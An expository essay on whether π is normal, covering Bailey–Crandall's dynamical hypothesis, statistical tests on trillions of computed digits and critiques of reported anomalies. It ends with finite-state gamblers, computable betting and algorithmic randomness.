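The iteration produces fewer mismatches for π than for log 2 because its tail shrinks faster, at about 1/(64n²) instead of 1/n. If the iterates spread evenly, the chance of a mismatch at position n is about 16 times the tail. Bailey and Crandall's figures give an expected total of about 0.25 mismatches over the infinite expansion. The expected number beyond the 100,000th position is about 1/400,000, which is a reasonable credence that their conjecture fails. Like Sze's probability for rounding errors, this credence reflects logical uncertainty.

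The perfect match is not evidence that π is normal. A mismatch that far out would require at least eight 0s in a row right after the mismatched digit, and many non-normal numbers have no such run.

### Proofs that do not need the hypothesis

The link between an iteration and normality also holds when the added terms are not ratios of polynomials, provided they tend to 0. In 2002, Bailey and Crandall's *Random Generators and Normal Numbers* used this link to prove, without assuming Hypothesis A, that some constants are normal. One of them is Stoneham's number α, the sum of the fractions 1/(3^k × 2^(3^k)). Its iteration adds 1/3^k when n is 3^k and nothing otherwise, so between additions it repeatedly doubles a fraction with denominator 3^k. Number theorists had already shown that the resulting fractions spread out more evenly as k grows. From their bounds, Bailey and Crandall deduced that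 the share of the first N iterates in any interval differs from the interval's length by at most a constant times (log N)²/√N.

Stoneham proved normality in base b for sums of 1/(c^k × b^(c^k)) when c is an odd prime and b satisfies a further condition. Bailey and Crandall proved it whenever b and c are greater than 1 and have no common factor. They also showed that the sum stays normal if any selection of its terms is moved one place further out, which gives uncountably many normal numbers. *A “Hot-Spot” Proof of Normality for the Alpha Constants* (Bailey, 2005) later gave an easier proof, using a theorem that a number is normal if, in the long run, no interval contains more than some fixed multiple of its fair share of the remainders.

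Distant digits of α are easy to compute, because only 209 of its terms matter for the googolth bit. Bailey and Crandall took 2.8 seconds on a workstation of the time to find that this bit is 0.

The method fails for log 2 because the iteration adds a fraction with a new denominator at every step. After n steps, x_n is a sum of n parts that repeat with different periods, and the latest parts have hardly started their cycles. Bailey and Crandall wrote that these difficulties "may be insurmountable".

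### Which constants the approach covers

Lagarias (2001), in *On the Normality of Arithmetical Constants*, points out that every real number has an iteration of this kind, because it can be written as a sum of terms ε_n/b^n with ε_n tending to 0, and the resulting iteration follows the number's digits. But some irrational numbers are not normal, so the conclusion of Hypothesis A can't hold for every such series. Bailey and Crandall give the example of the sum of n/2^(n²), whose binary expansion contains each whole number n written in binary and ending at position n². Every finite block of bits appears in the expansion, but almost all the bits are 0s, so the iterates neither settle down nor spread evenly.

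The hypothesis depends on restricting the added terms to ratios of polynomials. Lagarias saw no strong evidence that this is the right restriction. He noticed that all of Bailey and Crandall's examples meet a stricter condition: the denominator factors into linear terms with rational coefficients. For π, the denominator is (8n−7)(2n−1)(8n−3)(4n−1). The sums are then values of G-functions, a class of power series that Carl Ludwig Siegel introduced in 1929 and whose values number theorists can often prove irrational. If the linear factors are all different, the sum is either rational or transcendental (not algebraic), so it can't be √2, which is algebraic and irrational.

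Bailey and Crandall found it puzzling that their hypothesis covers π but not √2. They proposed a base-4 iteration for √2, but the terms it adds keep growing (1, 1/2, 1/2, 5/8, 7/8, 21/16 and so on) rather than decaying rapidly as they described. The tail therefore doesn't vanish, and the iteration doesn't follow the digits. A base-2 version that adds 1/2, 1/8, 1/16, 5/128 and so on, the coefficients of the power series for 1 − √(1−z), does follow the digits of 1 − 1/√2. For e, we can add 2^n/n! at step n. Neither set of terms is given by a ratio of polynomials in n, so Hypothesis A doesn't apply to √2 or e.

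The widest class of constants Lagarias considers uses power series that solve linear differential equations with polynomial coefficients, and it includes both √2 and e. The narrowest requires a series like the BBP formula in each of two bases that have no power in common. Log 2 qualifies, with bases 2 and 9, and so does π², with bases 16 and 729. Nobody has found a second such base for π, so a hypothesis limited to this class would not currently help with π.

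A conjecture by Hillel Furstenberg motivates the narrowest class. Repeatedly multiplying by 2 alone and keeping only the fractional part allows many kinds of behavior. For instance, uncountably many starting points have successive fractional parts that all stay between 1/25 and 24/25. Furstenberg conjectured that if a distribution of points stays the same under multiplication by either of two such bases, it must be an even spread, a spread over finitely many points, or a mixture of these. This resembles the choice in Hypothesis A, but Lagarias knew of no way to derive either conjecture from the other.

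### Whether the hypothesis makes the problem easier

In a 2001 Berkeley Lab news release, Bailey said that he and Crandall had turned an unapproachable problem into a more tractable one about chaotic processes. Lagarias wrote the same year that proving Hypothesis A "appears intractable". Because log 2 is irrational, the case of Hypothesis A for log 2 is true exactly when log 2 is normal in base 2. The same holds for π in base 16. The full hypothesis covers infinitely many other series, so it is at least as hard to prove as either case. The reformulation would make the problem easier only if the theory of chaotic maps had tools for it that number theory lacks.

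The usual tools of that theory describe what happens from almost every starting point, but Hypothesis A is about a single one. If we start the log 2 iteration at s instead of 0, it follows the binary digits of s + log 2. By Borel's theorem, the iterates spread evenly for almost every s, but for s = 1 − log 2 they converge to 0. Our original question is whether s = 0 is another exception.

Lagarias also states a weaker version, in which the iterates either settle down or come arbitrarily close to every point. This version would imply that every finite block of hexadecimal digits appears somewhere in π, but Lagarias had no proof of it either.

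Even a proof of the full hypothesis would leave open how often 7 appears among the decimal digits of π. The hypothesis allows b = 10 and would make log(9/10) normal in base 10, but π has no known series of the right form in that base. Bailey and Crandall's closest formula was π/2 = arcsin(9/10) + √19·S, where S is a base-10 series whose numerators are not polynomials. Even with polynomial numerators, the arcsine and the factor √19 would be obstacles, because adding an irrational number or multiplying by one can destroy normality.

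As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of Hypothesis A or of the cases for π and log 2. *On the Normality of the Concatenated Fibonacci Constant* (Mendonça, 2026) lists ζ(3) alongside π as a number that nobody has proved normal in any base. The normality of 0.11235813..., formed from the Fibonacci numbers in order, and of 0.248163264..., formed from the powers of 2, is also unresolved.

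## Statistical tests on trillions of digits

Nobody has proved how often any digit appears in π, so the only direct evidence comes from counting computed digits. *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2012) recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann proposed the first computation of π on an electronic computer, the ENIAC, partly to learn how the digits are distributed. That run, in 1949, gave 2,037 decimals.

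The ten counts will hardly ever be exactly equal, even for random digits, so we need to know how much they should differ. If we roll a fair ten-sided die N times, we expect N/10 sevens. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from N/10, is √(0.09N). The count is within one standard deviation of N/10 about two thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. For a million rolls, one standard deviation is 300.

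### A chi-square test on a million decimals

Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, counted the digits of π from the opening 3 to the millionth decimal. Leaving out the opening 3 gives these counts:

| Digit | Count | Difference from 100,000 | Difference squared, divided by 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,959 | −41 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 99,758 | −242 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 100,026 | +26 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 100,229 | +229 | 0.524 |
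| 4 | 100,230 | +230 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 100,359 | +359 | 1.289 |
| 6 | 99,548 | −452 | 2.043 |
| 7 | 99,800 | −200 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 99,985 | −15 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 100,106 | +106 | 0.112 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0 | 5.509 |

The total of the last column, 5.51, is the chi-square statistic. Squaring stops the surpluses and shortages from cancelling, and dividing by the expected count puts samples of different sizes on the same scale. With a fair die, each squared difference averages 90,000, so each row contributes 0.9 on average and the whole column averages 9. The test has 9 degrees of freedom because the counts must add up to a million, so any nine of them determine the tenth.

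The p-value is the probability that a fair die would give a total at least as large as the one we found. For 5.51 with 9 degrees of freedom, it is 0.79, so about four out of five random samples would be more uneven than the first million decimals of π. A total above 16.9 would happen 5% of the time and one above 21.7 would happen 1% of the time. By convention, many researchers reject the hypothesis of random digits when the p-value is below 0.05 or 0.01.

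We calculated the p-value of 0.79 by assuming that the digits of π behave like rolls of a fair die, and these ten counts give us no reason to drop that assumption. But because the p-value depends on the assumption, it can't also be the probability that the assumption is true. It doesn't mean there is a 79% chance that π is normal, or even that its digits are evenly distributed.

The counts also don't depend on the order of the digits. The predictable repeating number 0.01234567890123456789... has a chi-square total of 0 after its first million digits, the best possible score. Checking which digits follow which can catch such a pattern. Thimons found that after any given digit of π, each of the ten digits came next between 9.74% and 10.23% of the time. One standard deviation is about 0.095 percentage points here, so the furthest of the hundred percentages is 2.7 standard deviations from 10%.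 That is about what we should expect from the most extreme of a hundred, though it would look suspicious in a single comparison.

### The largest samples

Yee's *y-cruncher*, a page about the program of that name, lists the record computations of π and other constants. On 25 October 2026 the record for π was still StorageReview's 314 trillion decimals, and nobody appears to have announced a longer computation since. The table lists some of the computations leading up to that record and, for each, the standard deviation of one digit's frequency in a random sample of the same size.

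| Year | Who | Decimals of π | Standard deviation of a frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | ENIAC team | 2,037 | 0.0066 |
| 2013 | Shigeru Kondo | 12.1 trillion | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2016 | Peter Trueb | 22.5 trillion | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2019 | Emma Haruka Iwao | 31.4 trillion | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2022 | Emma Haruka Iwao | 100 trillion | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2024 | StorageReview | 202 trillion | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2025 | Linus Media Group | 300 trillion | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
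| 2025 | StorageReview | 314 trillion | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

For Trueb's sample, the standard error is √(0.09 / 22,459,157,718,361), or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the digits behave like die rolls with some fixed probability of a 7, this sample determines that probability to within about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ at the 95% level. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so StorageReview's sample, which is 14 times as large, is less than four times as precise. In the full 314 trillion digits, the 7s fall short of one tenth by 498,942. The standard deviation is 5.3 million, so the count is unusually close to its expected value.

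In *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, Trueb (2016) counted every block of one, two or three digits in his 22.5 trillion decimals and in the corresponding 18.7 trillion hexadecimal digits. None of the 1,110 decimal blocks or 4,368 hexadecimal blocks had a frequency more than four standard deviations from its expected value. If the digits were random, the chance of this would be about 70%, and we should expect two or three of the 5,478 counts to be off by more than 3.5 standard deviations.

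Trueb also compared the variance of the frequencies with its expected value. For single decimal digits, the variance was 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the expected value was 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. This 25% excess is unremarkable, because a variance estimated from only ten numbers typically varies by nearly half. The largest discrepancy among his six comparisons was for three-digit decimal blocks, whose frequencies varied slightly less than expected, by 1.33 standard deviations.

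Razeto and Rossi tested all 314 trillion decimals, mainly by using them to estimate π. They split the digits into groups of 14 and treated each group as a point in the unit square, with the first seven digits as one coordinate and the last seven as the other. If the points are spread evenly, a share π/4 of them should lie within distance 1 of the corner at (0, 0), because that region is a quarter of a circle. Of 22,428,557,114,832 points, 17,615,350,257,158 did. Four times the observed share is 3.14159313, with a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of 0.00000035. The true value is 3.14159265, so the estimate is 1.4 standard errors too high. Random points would miss by at least this much about 17% of the time (p = 0.17).

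Most of the excess probably comes from the method. Cutting off each coordinate after seven digits moves the points toward the corner by an average of 0.00000005 along each axis, which brings a few extra points inside the circle. This should raise the estimate by about 0.0000004, slightly more than the standard error. After correcting for this, the estimate is only about 0.2 standard errors from the value expected for random digits, and the p-value is about 0.8. (One passage in the paper mentions eight digits per coordinate, but the number of points is consistent only with seven.)

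Still, a single estimate can't show much about trillions of digits, because any sequence that put the right share of points inside the circle would pass, whatever other patterns it had. Razeto and Rossi also ran a more demanding check, although they presented it mainly as a way to rule out programming errors. For each of the 628 published files, which hold 500 billion digits apiece, they counted how often each of the ten million possible seven-digit numbers appeared and ran a chi-square test on the counts. Random digits would give each number about 7,143 appearances per file, with a standard deviation of about 85. The 628 p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for random digits, which should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 31 of 628 tests. If all 628 had been close to 1, the counts would have been more even than chance would produce.

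Even a test on a billion digits can be uninformative. Sevcik (2018), in *Fractal analysis of Pi normality*, treated the first billion decimals as the heights of a jagged line and estimated its fractal dimension, a measure of how densely the line fills the plane. The estimate rose from 1.23 for ten digits to 1.888 for a billion, approaching 2, and shuffled digits behaved in the same way. Sevcik took this as support for normality, but the formula depends almost entirely on the average jump from one digit to the next. For random digits the average jump is 3.3, which gives 1.888 for a billion digits. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches 2 for any sequence with a steady average jump above 0, including the repeating digits of 0.494949....

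For e and √2, far more digits have been computed than tested. Yee lists 35 trillion decimals of e (Jordan Ranous, 2023) and 28 trillion of √2 (Teck Por Lim, 2025). The large tests cited in *Digits of pi* (Roba and Podnieks, 2025) cover far fewer. In 2022 Simon Plouffe searched for patterns in the first trillion decimals of π and the first billion of ten other constants, including e, √2, √3 and log 2, and found none. A billion digits determine a frequency to about one part in 100,000, an error over 500 times larger than that of the record sample of π.

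### Apparent anomalies

People have also reported features of the digits that seemed hard to reconcile with chance. The first was a shortage of 7s. In 1872 Augustus De Morgan noted that William Shanks's 607 decimals of π contained few of them, and the table that Samora gives shows 44, where we should expect about 61. The chance of 44 or fewer is only slightly over 1% if we decide in advance to look at the 7s. But De Morgan noticed the 7s because their count was unusual. The chance that at least one of the ten digits would be as far from its expected count, in either direction, is over 20%. The chi-square test takes all ten counts into account, and for Shanks's digits it gives 7.28 and a p-value of 0.61. (Shanks had also made a mistake, so his last 80 digits were wrong.)

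Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, which is the problem of multiple testing. If we run m independent tests on random digits and reject randomness whenever a p-value is below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m, or 64% for 20 tests. One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that with 20 tests we reject only below 0.0025. This works when we know how many tests were run. It is harder to apply when someone notices something odd in the digits and then designs a test for it, because we would need to count all the other oddities they might have noticed.

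The early digits of e raise the opposite worry, that they are too evenly distributed. The ENIAC computed about 2,000 of them in 1949, and their chi-square total was about 1.1, where random digits average 9. Fewer than one random sample in a thousand is so even. Bailey and colleagues cite this period for "provable abnormalities" in e, but that phrase is too strong if it suggests anything about the whole expansion, because we can't derive a limiting frequency from 2,000 digits. Their evenness is also one striking result from many possible tests on many possible constants. Later digits are the natural check, and Plouffe found no pattern in a billion.

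π has a milder example. Bailey and colleagues print Yasumasa Kanada's counts for the first trillion hexadecimal digits, and from these we can calculate a chi-square total of 7.9 with 15 degrees of freedom. About 93% of random samples are more uneven. Nobody would think much of this, since one sample in fourteen is at least as even.

### Ganz's 222 blocks

Reinhard Ganz made a more serious claim in 2014, in a paper arguing that the decimal expansion of π "is not statistically random". Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in Computational Science*, describe his test and repeat it. It has four steps:

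1. Divide the first 10 trillion decimals, apart from a small remainder, into 222 blocks of 45 billion digits, and cut each block into groups of nine.
2. In each block, count the groups with at least five identical digits in a row, such as 157777704. Random digits should give about 2.3 million.
3. Write 1 for a block with more than 2.3 million and 0 for any other. Random digits should make the 222 results behave like coin tosses.
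4. Measure the lengths of the runs of identical results, and compare runs in pairs, first neighbouring runs and then runs half the list apart. The differences in length should be distributed symmetrically around 0.

Ganz's statistics for the two comparisons were 3.93 and 3.50. Both were above the threshold of 3.49, which was chosen so that random digits should give a statistic above 3.49 or below -3.49 one time in a thousand. Bailey and colleagues got the same values, so he had not miscalculated. They then repeated the tests, changing only the block size, with 213, 217, 226, 231, 236, 241, 246, 252 and 258 blocks. Neither statistic reached the threshold in any of the nine cases. They concluded that Ganz's evidence was unconvincing and that they couldn't rule out cherry-picking or, more charitably, a fluke.

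Trying ten block sizes doesn't fully account for Ganz's result, because a one-in-a-thousand event would still turn up in only about 1% of such searches. But he made other choices too. He could have used groups of eight or ten digits, or runs of four identical digits, or compared something other than run lengths, and he gave no reason from the mathematics of π to prefer this combination. It is also hard to see what defect in the digits would show up with 222 blocks but not with 217 or 226. The best check would be to run his test, unchanged, on digits he had not seen, and the published digits now include thirty more stretches of 10 trillion.

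### Podnieks and the law of the iterated logarithm

Karlis Podnieks has argued, first alone in 2014 and then with Paula Roba, that the digits fluctuate in the wrong way. Roba and Podnieks add up the first n decimals of a constant and compare the sum with 4.5n, its expected value for random digits. The standard deviation of such a sum is √(8.25n). The law of the iterated logarithm describes the largest fluctuations of a random sum. If we divide the deviation from 4.5n by

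√(2 × 8.25 × n × log log n)

and call the result δ, then with probability 1 δ keeps returning close to both +1 and −1 as n grows, and goes beyond them by less and less.

In 2014, after looking at 10 million decimals each of π, e and √2, Podnieks conjectured that δ converges to 0, which would have made the digits more even than random ones. Roba and Podnieks then tested a billion digits of twelve constants, and 10 billion of π. They reported that the conjecture fails soon after the ten-millionth digit, except perhaps for e, the golden ratio, log 2 and log 10. But they still didn't see the swings between −1 and +1. For π, δ stays between 0.24 and 0.60 from about the 1.9 billionth digit to the 10 billionth. For √2, it stays between −0.60 and −0.15 from the 100 millionth to the billionth. They also plotted all the deviations up to a billion digits, measured in standard deviations, and the plots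 looked nothing like the bell curve of the central limit theorem. They concluded that none of the twelve constants produces its first billion digits in a "truly random" way.

But random digits would often look the same. The central limit theorem applies to many separate sequences, each stopped at the same n. Roba and Podnieks instead use one sequence stopped at many different n, and the sums at neighbouring positions share almost all their digits. For random digits, the deviations at positions m < n, measured in standard deviations, have correlation √(m/n). Between the 1.9 billionth and the 10 billionth digit, this is 0.44. So 8 billion points on their plot amount to only a few independent observations, and we should not expect them to form a bell curve.

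The chance that a random sum stays on one side of its expected value between positions m and n is (2/π) × arcsin √(m/n), which is 29% for the stretch of π and 20% for the stretch of √2. The chance that a random sum spends more than nine tenths of a long run on one side is 41%, so this should happen to about five of twelve random sequences. Roba and Podnieks count seven constants whose sums stay mostly on one side, which is not a surprising number.

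It is also unsurprising that δ stays well inside ±1. At the 10 billionth digit, δ = 1 corresponds to 2.5 standard deviations, which random sums exceed at about one position in eighty. Under the law, such excursions recur forever, but enormous stretches can pass without one, and no finite number of digits can violate the law. Even if the law failed for π, π could still be normal, because normality only requires the deviation to become negligible compared with n, whereas the law concerns its size compared with √(n log log n).

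### From a finite sample to an infinite expansion

None of these anomalies is good evidence against the normality of π. But the tests can detect uneven digits, such as those of the Erdős–Borwein constant, 1 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/15 + ..., whose denominators are each one less than a power of 2. *Normality and the Digits of π* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2012) reports that Crandall and Mitchell computed the constant's first 2^43 bits and found 4,436,987,456,570 ones and 4,359,105,565,638 zeros. The ones make up 50.44%, which is over 26,000 standard deviations above one half. If the first 16 trillion bits of π had an imbalance even a thousandth as large, anyone counting them would have noticed.

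This imbalance doesn't prove that the Erdős–Borwein constant isn't normal, because it may fade further out, as the shortage of 0s in Champernowne's number does. Tests on a finite number of digits can't prove or disprove that a number is normal, since any digits could follow the ones we tested.

The samples are also too small to test most of what normality requires. A given block of 13 digits should appear about 31 times in 314 trillion decimals, so we could compare the frequencies of such blocks only roughly. There are 10^15 blocks of 15 digits, and most of them can't appear in a sample of that size.

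Bailey and colleagues (2012) nevertheless tried to draw a conclusion about the infinite expansion. They first checked 15,925,868,541,400 bits of π against a definition of normality for finite strings. For a string of n bits, this definition requires the frequency of every block of up to log₂ log₂ n bits (here, five) to be within √(log₂ n / n) of its expected value. The bits of π pass easily. The numbers of 0s and 1s differ by 2,243,032, whereas in a random string of this length they would typically differ by about 4 million. But the definition is very lenient, since it would allow the count of 1s to be 13 standard deviations from its expected value.

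They then modelled the positions of the 1s as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random times, such as clicks of a Geiger counter. In this model the gaps between successive 1s are independent, and a gap is longer than d places with probability e^(−d/2). If π is normal, gaps of every length must occur somewhere. In the 16 trillion bits, they found values up to d = 42 but not 43. From this they calculated

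(1 − e^(−21))^9,274,770,297,096 × e^(−21) = 4.3497 × 10^(−3064)

and interpreted the result as the credibility of the decision that π is not normal. They concluded that non-normality is "extraordinarily unlikely".

The number is so small because the model overestimates the chance of long gaps. Bits come at whole-number positions, and a gap is longer than d places only if the next d bits are all 0. With fair coin tosses this has probability 1/2^d, which is much less than e^(−d/2) when d is large. For d = 42, the model gives one in 1.3 billion, but the correct figure is one in 4.4 trillion. With the correct figure, the first factor changes from about 10^(−3054) to 0.12, and the product becomes about 3 × 10^(−14). The product is still small almost entirely because of the second factor, the chance of a long gap at one particular place, which would be tiny for any random sequence. The exponent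 is also doubtful, because it is supposed to count gaps between 1s, and by the paper's own figures the sample contains only about 7.96 trillion 1s.

The argument would fail even with correct arithmetic, because the formula gives the probability of an observation if π is normal, not the probability that π is not normal given that observation. If anything, a very small value should count against the assumptions used to calculate it. Under the Poisson model, a gap longer than 42 should have appeared after about a billion 1s, so waiting trillions would be a reason to reject the model, though such a wait is ordinary for fair coin tosses. An earlier calculation by the same authors with 400 million bits gave 2.6 × 10^(−66), so the value shrinks drastically as the sample grows, and they read this as stronger support for normality.

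The probability of normality depends on how well it predicts the digits compared with the alternatives, and on how much credence each deserved beforehand. It also depends heavily on which alternatives we consider. Suppose we look only at the 7s, and treat the digits as die rolls with an unknown probability of a 7. We can then use the count of 7s in the 314 trillion decimals to compare the hypothesis that this probability is exactly one tenth with several alternatives, each of which makes every value in some range equally likely.

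| Rival claim about the 7s | Odds the count gives in favor of exactly one tenth |
|---|---|
| Probability anywhere from 0 to 1 | 23 million to 1 |
| Within one millionth of one tenth | 47 to 1 |
| Within one hundred-millionth of one tenth | 1.06 to 1 |
| One tenth up to the 314 trillionth place, something else after it | 1 to 1 |

To get their new odds, a reasoner multiplies these odds by the odds they gave the two claims before seeing the count. The count is overwhelming evidence in the first row and no evidence in the last. Counting the other digits and longer blocks would add evidence against rivals like those in the first three rows, but would not change the odds in the last row.

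Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that π is normal, 0.4 that it departs from normality in a way that would show up in the first 314 trillion decimals, and 0.1 that it departs only later. The tests practically eliminate the second possibility, so her credence in normality rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. More tests on the same digits won't raise it further. By Borel's theorem, someone who treats π as a number picked uniformly at random has a credence of 1 in its normality before seeing any digits, and learns nothing about it from the tests.

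A low credence in late departures seems reasonable. Nothing in the definition of π singles out the quadrillionth decimal place or any other, and nobody has suggested an explanation for a sudden change there. A slow drift is harder to dismiss, because number theory has examples of patterns that hold much further than anyone can compute and then fail. For every x that anyone has checked exactly, the number of primes up to x is smaller than the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often, and the first reversal is thought to lie near 10^316.

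## Normal, random and unpredictable are different properties

A proof that π is normal in base 10 would not by itself justify a credence of one tenth in a particular digit. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112..., is normal in base 10, yet a person can work out its digits by hand, even extremely far into the expansion.

To find the millionth digit, we first count the places taken up by numbers with fewer than six digits. There are 9 places for one-digit numbers, 180 for two-digit numbers, 2,700 for three-digit numbers, 36,000 for four-digit numbers and 450,000 for five-digit numbers. That makes 488,889, which leaves 511,111 places for six-digit numbers. Since 511,111 = 6 × 85,185 + 1, these places hold the 85,185 numbers from 100000 to 185184 and then the first digit of 185185, so the millionth digit is 1.

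The same arithmetic reaches the googolth digit:

1. The numbers with at most k digits take k × 10^k − (10^k − 1)/9 places. For k = 98 this is about 97.9% of a googol, and for k = 99 it is nearly ten googols, so the googolth digit belongs to a 99-digit number.
2. The number of places left over is a 2 followed by 98 ones. Dividing it by 99 gives some quotient q and a remainder of 46, so we want the 46th digit of 10^98 + q.
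3. That number is a 1 followed by the block 021324354657687991, repeated until there are 99 digits in all. Its 46th digit is a 4.

Anyone who has followed these steps should be nearly certain of the 4, although every digit has a limiting frequency of exactly one tenth.

Nor does a credence of one tenth require normality. Imagine a sequence divided into stretches that end at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In every other stretch all the digits are 7s, and in the rest they come from a fair ten-sided die that someone rolled in secret. The share of 7s never settles. It climbs to about 92% by the end of each stretch of 7s and falls to about 18% by the end of each stretch of rolls. But if the stretch that ends at the googolth position is one of the rolled ones, one tenth is the right credence that the googolth digit is a 7. (A cryptographic pseudorandom generator with a secret key could replace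 the die.)

The stretches of 7s in this sequence are easy to predict. A sequence that was hard to predict throughout would have to be normal, by a theorem about gamblers with very little memory.

### Betting with a fixed memory

A gambler, or martingale, is a rule for betting on the next digit from the digits seen so far. It starts with $1. Before each digit, it divides all its money among the ten possibilities, without borrowing, and it gets back ten times whatever it put on the digit that comes up. It can skip a bet by putting a tenth of its money on each digit, which leaves its total unchanged. The odds are fair because the ten possible amounts after a bet average to the amount before it. A gambler wins on a sequence if its money eventually passes every bound.

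*Asymptotic Divergences and Strong Dichotomy* (Huang, Lutz and colleagues, 2019) defines a finite-state gambler by a finite set of states, a starting state, a table giving the next state for each state and digit, and a fixed division of the money for each state. The current state is the gambler's only record of the past.

Claus-Peter Schnorr and Hermann Stimm proved in 1972 that a sequence of digits is normal exactly when no finite-state gambler wins on it. In 2005 Chris Bourke, John Hitchcock and N. V. Vinodchandran used the entropy of blocks of digits to give another proof that, for every non-normal sequence, some finite-state gambler wins.

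Suppose 7s make up 20% of a sequence and the other nine digits share the rest equally. A gambler with a single state can put 20% of its money on 7 every time and divide the rest equally. Each 7 then doubles its money, and each other digit multiplies it by 8/9. After 100 digits with twenty 7s, it has

2^20 × (8/9)^80 ≈ $85.

If ten of the 100 digits are 7s, as we would expect from a fair ten-sided die, it ends with less than 3 cents. It needs at least fifteen 7s to make a profit.

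A gambler needs memory to exploit some patterns. In the repeating sequence 01234567890123456789..., the digits are equally frequent, so a gambler with one state can't win. A gambler with ten states can remember the last digit, stake everything on the next one and multiply its money by ten each time. In Campbell's expansion, where the block 01 has frequency 3/200, a 1 follows 15% of the 0s. A gambler with two states can bet only after a 0, putting 15% of its money on 1 and dividing the rest equally among the other nine digits. This turns $1 into about $200,000 over 10,000 digits, provided the digits occur in those proportions.

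### Why the theorem holds

The winning gambler for a general non-normal sequence works like the last two examples. It reads the digits in groups of k, and its state records the part of the current group that it has read so far. For pairs this takes eleven states. Let p(u) be the share of its money that it effectively puts on the group u, and let f(u) be the share of the groups so far that are equal to u. Then its money after n groups is 2 to the power of

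n × [D(f, even) − D(f, p)],

where "even" gives every group the same share and D(f, p) is the sum of f(u) × log₂(f(u)/p(u)) over all groups. D is a measure of how far p is from f (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. So the gambler makes money whenever its division is closer to the actual frequencies than an even division is.

If the sequence is not normal, then for some k the frequencies of the groups don't converge to an even distribution, so they keep returning close to some fixed uneven one. A gambler that uses a p close enough to that uneven distribution has exponentially growing winnings at those moments. It may lose most of its money in between, since the frequencies can drift away, so the definition of winning doesn't require the money to stay high. The theorem also doesn't identify which p to use, and no finite stretch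 of digits can determine it.

Bienvenu, Cifuentes and Gimbert sketch the other direction in *Characterizing normality via automata and random matrix products* (2026), starting with a gambler that has only one state. In a normal sequence, each digit appears about n/10 times among the first n, so the gambler's money is roughly G^n, where G is the geometric mean of its ten multipliers. The ordinary average of the multipliers is 1 because the odds are fair, and a geometric mean is less than the ordinary average unless all the numbers are equal. The money therefore shrinks exponentially unless the gambler never bets. For the gambler that favors 7, G is about 0.964, a loss of about 3.6% per digit.

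For a gambler with more than one state, the argument uses a theorem that V. N. Agafonov published in 1968. If a finite-state machine picks out infinitely many digits of a normal sequence, deciding on each before reading it, the digits it picks also form a normal sequence. So the ten digits come up equally often after each state that keeps recurring, and the argument for one state applies to each such state separately. Each of these states recurs at a positive share of all positions, so a gambler that keeps betting in any of them loses money at an exponential rate.

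Letting the gambler toss coins doesn't help. *The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm theorems for probabilistic automata* (2025) shows that on a normal sequence its money still ends up constant or shrinks exponentially, with probability 1. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that its money, averaged over the possible coin tosses, converges to a finite value, so even rare lucky runs can't make the average grow without limit.

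### Adding memory and time

Every finite-state gambler fails on Champernowne's number, even though a person can compute its googolth digit. To predict the number digit by digit, a gambler has to remember which whole number the sequence has reached, and those whole numbers keep getting longer. Around position n, this takes on the order of log n digits of memory, which is very little but eventually more than any fixed number of states can hold. A gambler whose memory can grow at this rate multiplies its money by ten at every digit.

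The theorem is also only about the long run. A finite-state gambler with 314 trillion states, one for each published decimal of π, could stake everything on the right digit each time and then stop betting. It would multiply its money by 10^(314 trillion), whether or not π is normal, but this would not count as winning because its money stops growing. Similarly, there is a finite-state gambler that counts to the googolth position and stakes everything on the correct digit, although nobody can say which digit that is. Normality therefore doesn't limit what a gambler can predict at any one position.

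Nobody knows whether a finite-state gambler can win on π's decimals, since this is the question of whether π is normal in base 10. But a gambler with memory of order log n and plenty of time can win, because Yap and Allender and colleagues showed that this much memory is enough to compute π's nth digit.

Theorists often limit time instead. A polynomial-time gambler may take up to n^k steps, for some fixed k, before betting on the nth digit. Computing the first n digits of π takes only slightly more than n steps, so this gambler can compute each digit and stake everything on it, turning one dollar into 10^100 dollars after a hundred digits. So π is not random for polynomial-time gamblers, whether or not it is normal. *Subcomputable Schnorr Randomness* (2016) states more generally that a sequence is not even weakly random for a class of methods that can compute it.

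This doesn't make the googolth digit any easier to find. The gambler's time limit grows with the position, so by the googolth digit the gambler may take 10^100 steps or more. That limit is reasonable for someone who has read all the earlier digits, since reading them takes at least that long. Someone given only the position n needs a method whose running time is bounded by a power of the number of digits in n. There is such a method for Champernowne's number, but nobody knows one for π.

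### Algorithmic randomness

The strictest common definition of a random sequence, Martin-Löf randomness, puts no limit on time or memory. *Probabilistic vs deterministic gamblers* (2021) states the Levin–Schnorr theorem, which says that a binary sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant d such that, for every n, the shortest program that prints the first n bits is at least n − d bits long, so no opening stretch can be compressed by more than d bits. The programs must be in a format where no complete program is the beginning of another.

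The bits of π fail this test badly. A program that prints the first n of them needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, so its length grows about as fast as log n. A random sequence as long as the published 314 trillion decimals would take about 10^15 bits to encode, but a page of code can reproduce those decimals of π, given enough time and storage.

Martin-Löf randomness has an equivalent definition in terms of betting. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) recounts Schnorr's proof that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no lower-semicomputable martingale wins on it. These martingales include every betting strategy for which a program can calculate the gambler's money, and some for which a program can only approach the amount from below, with no way to tell how close the estimate is.

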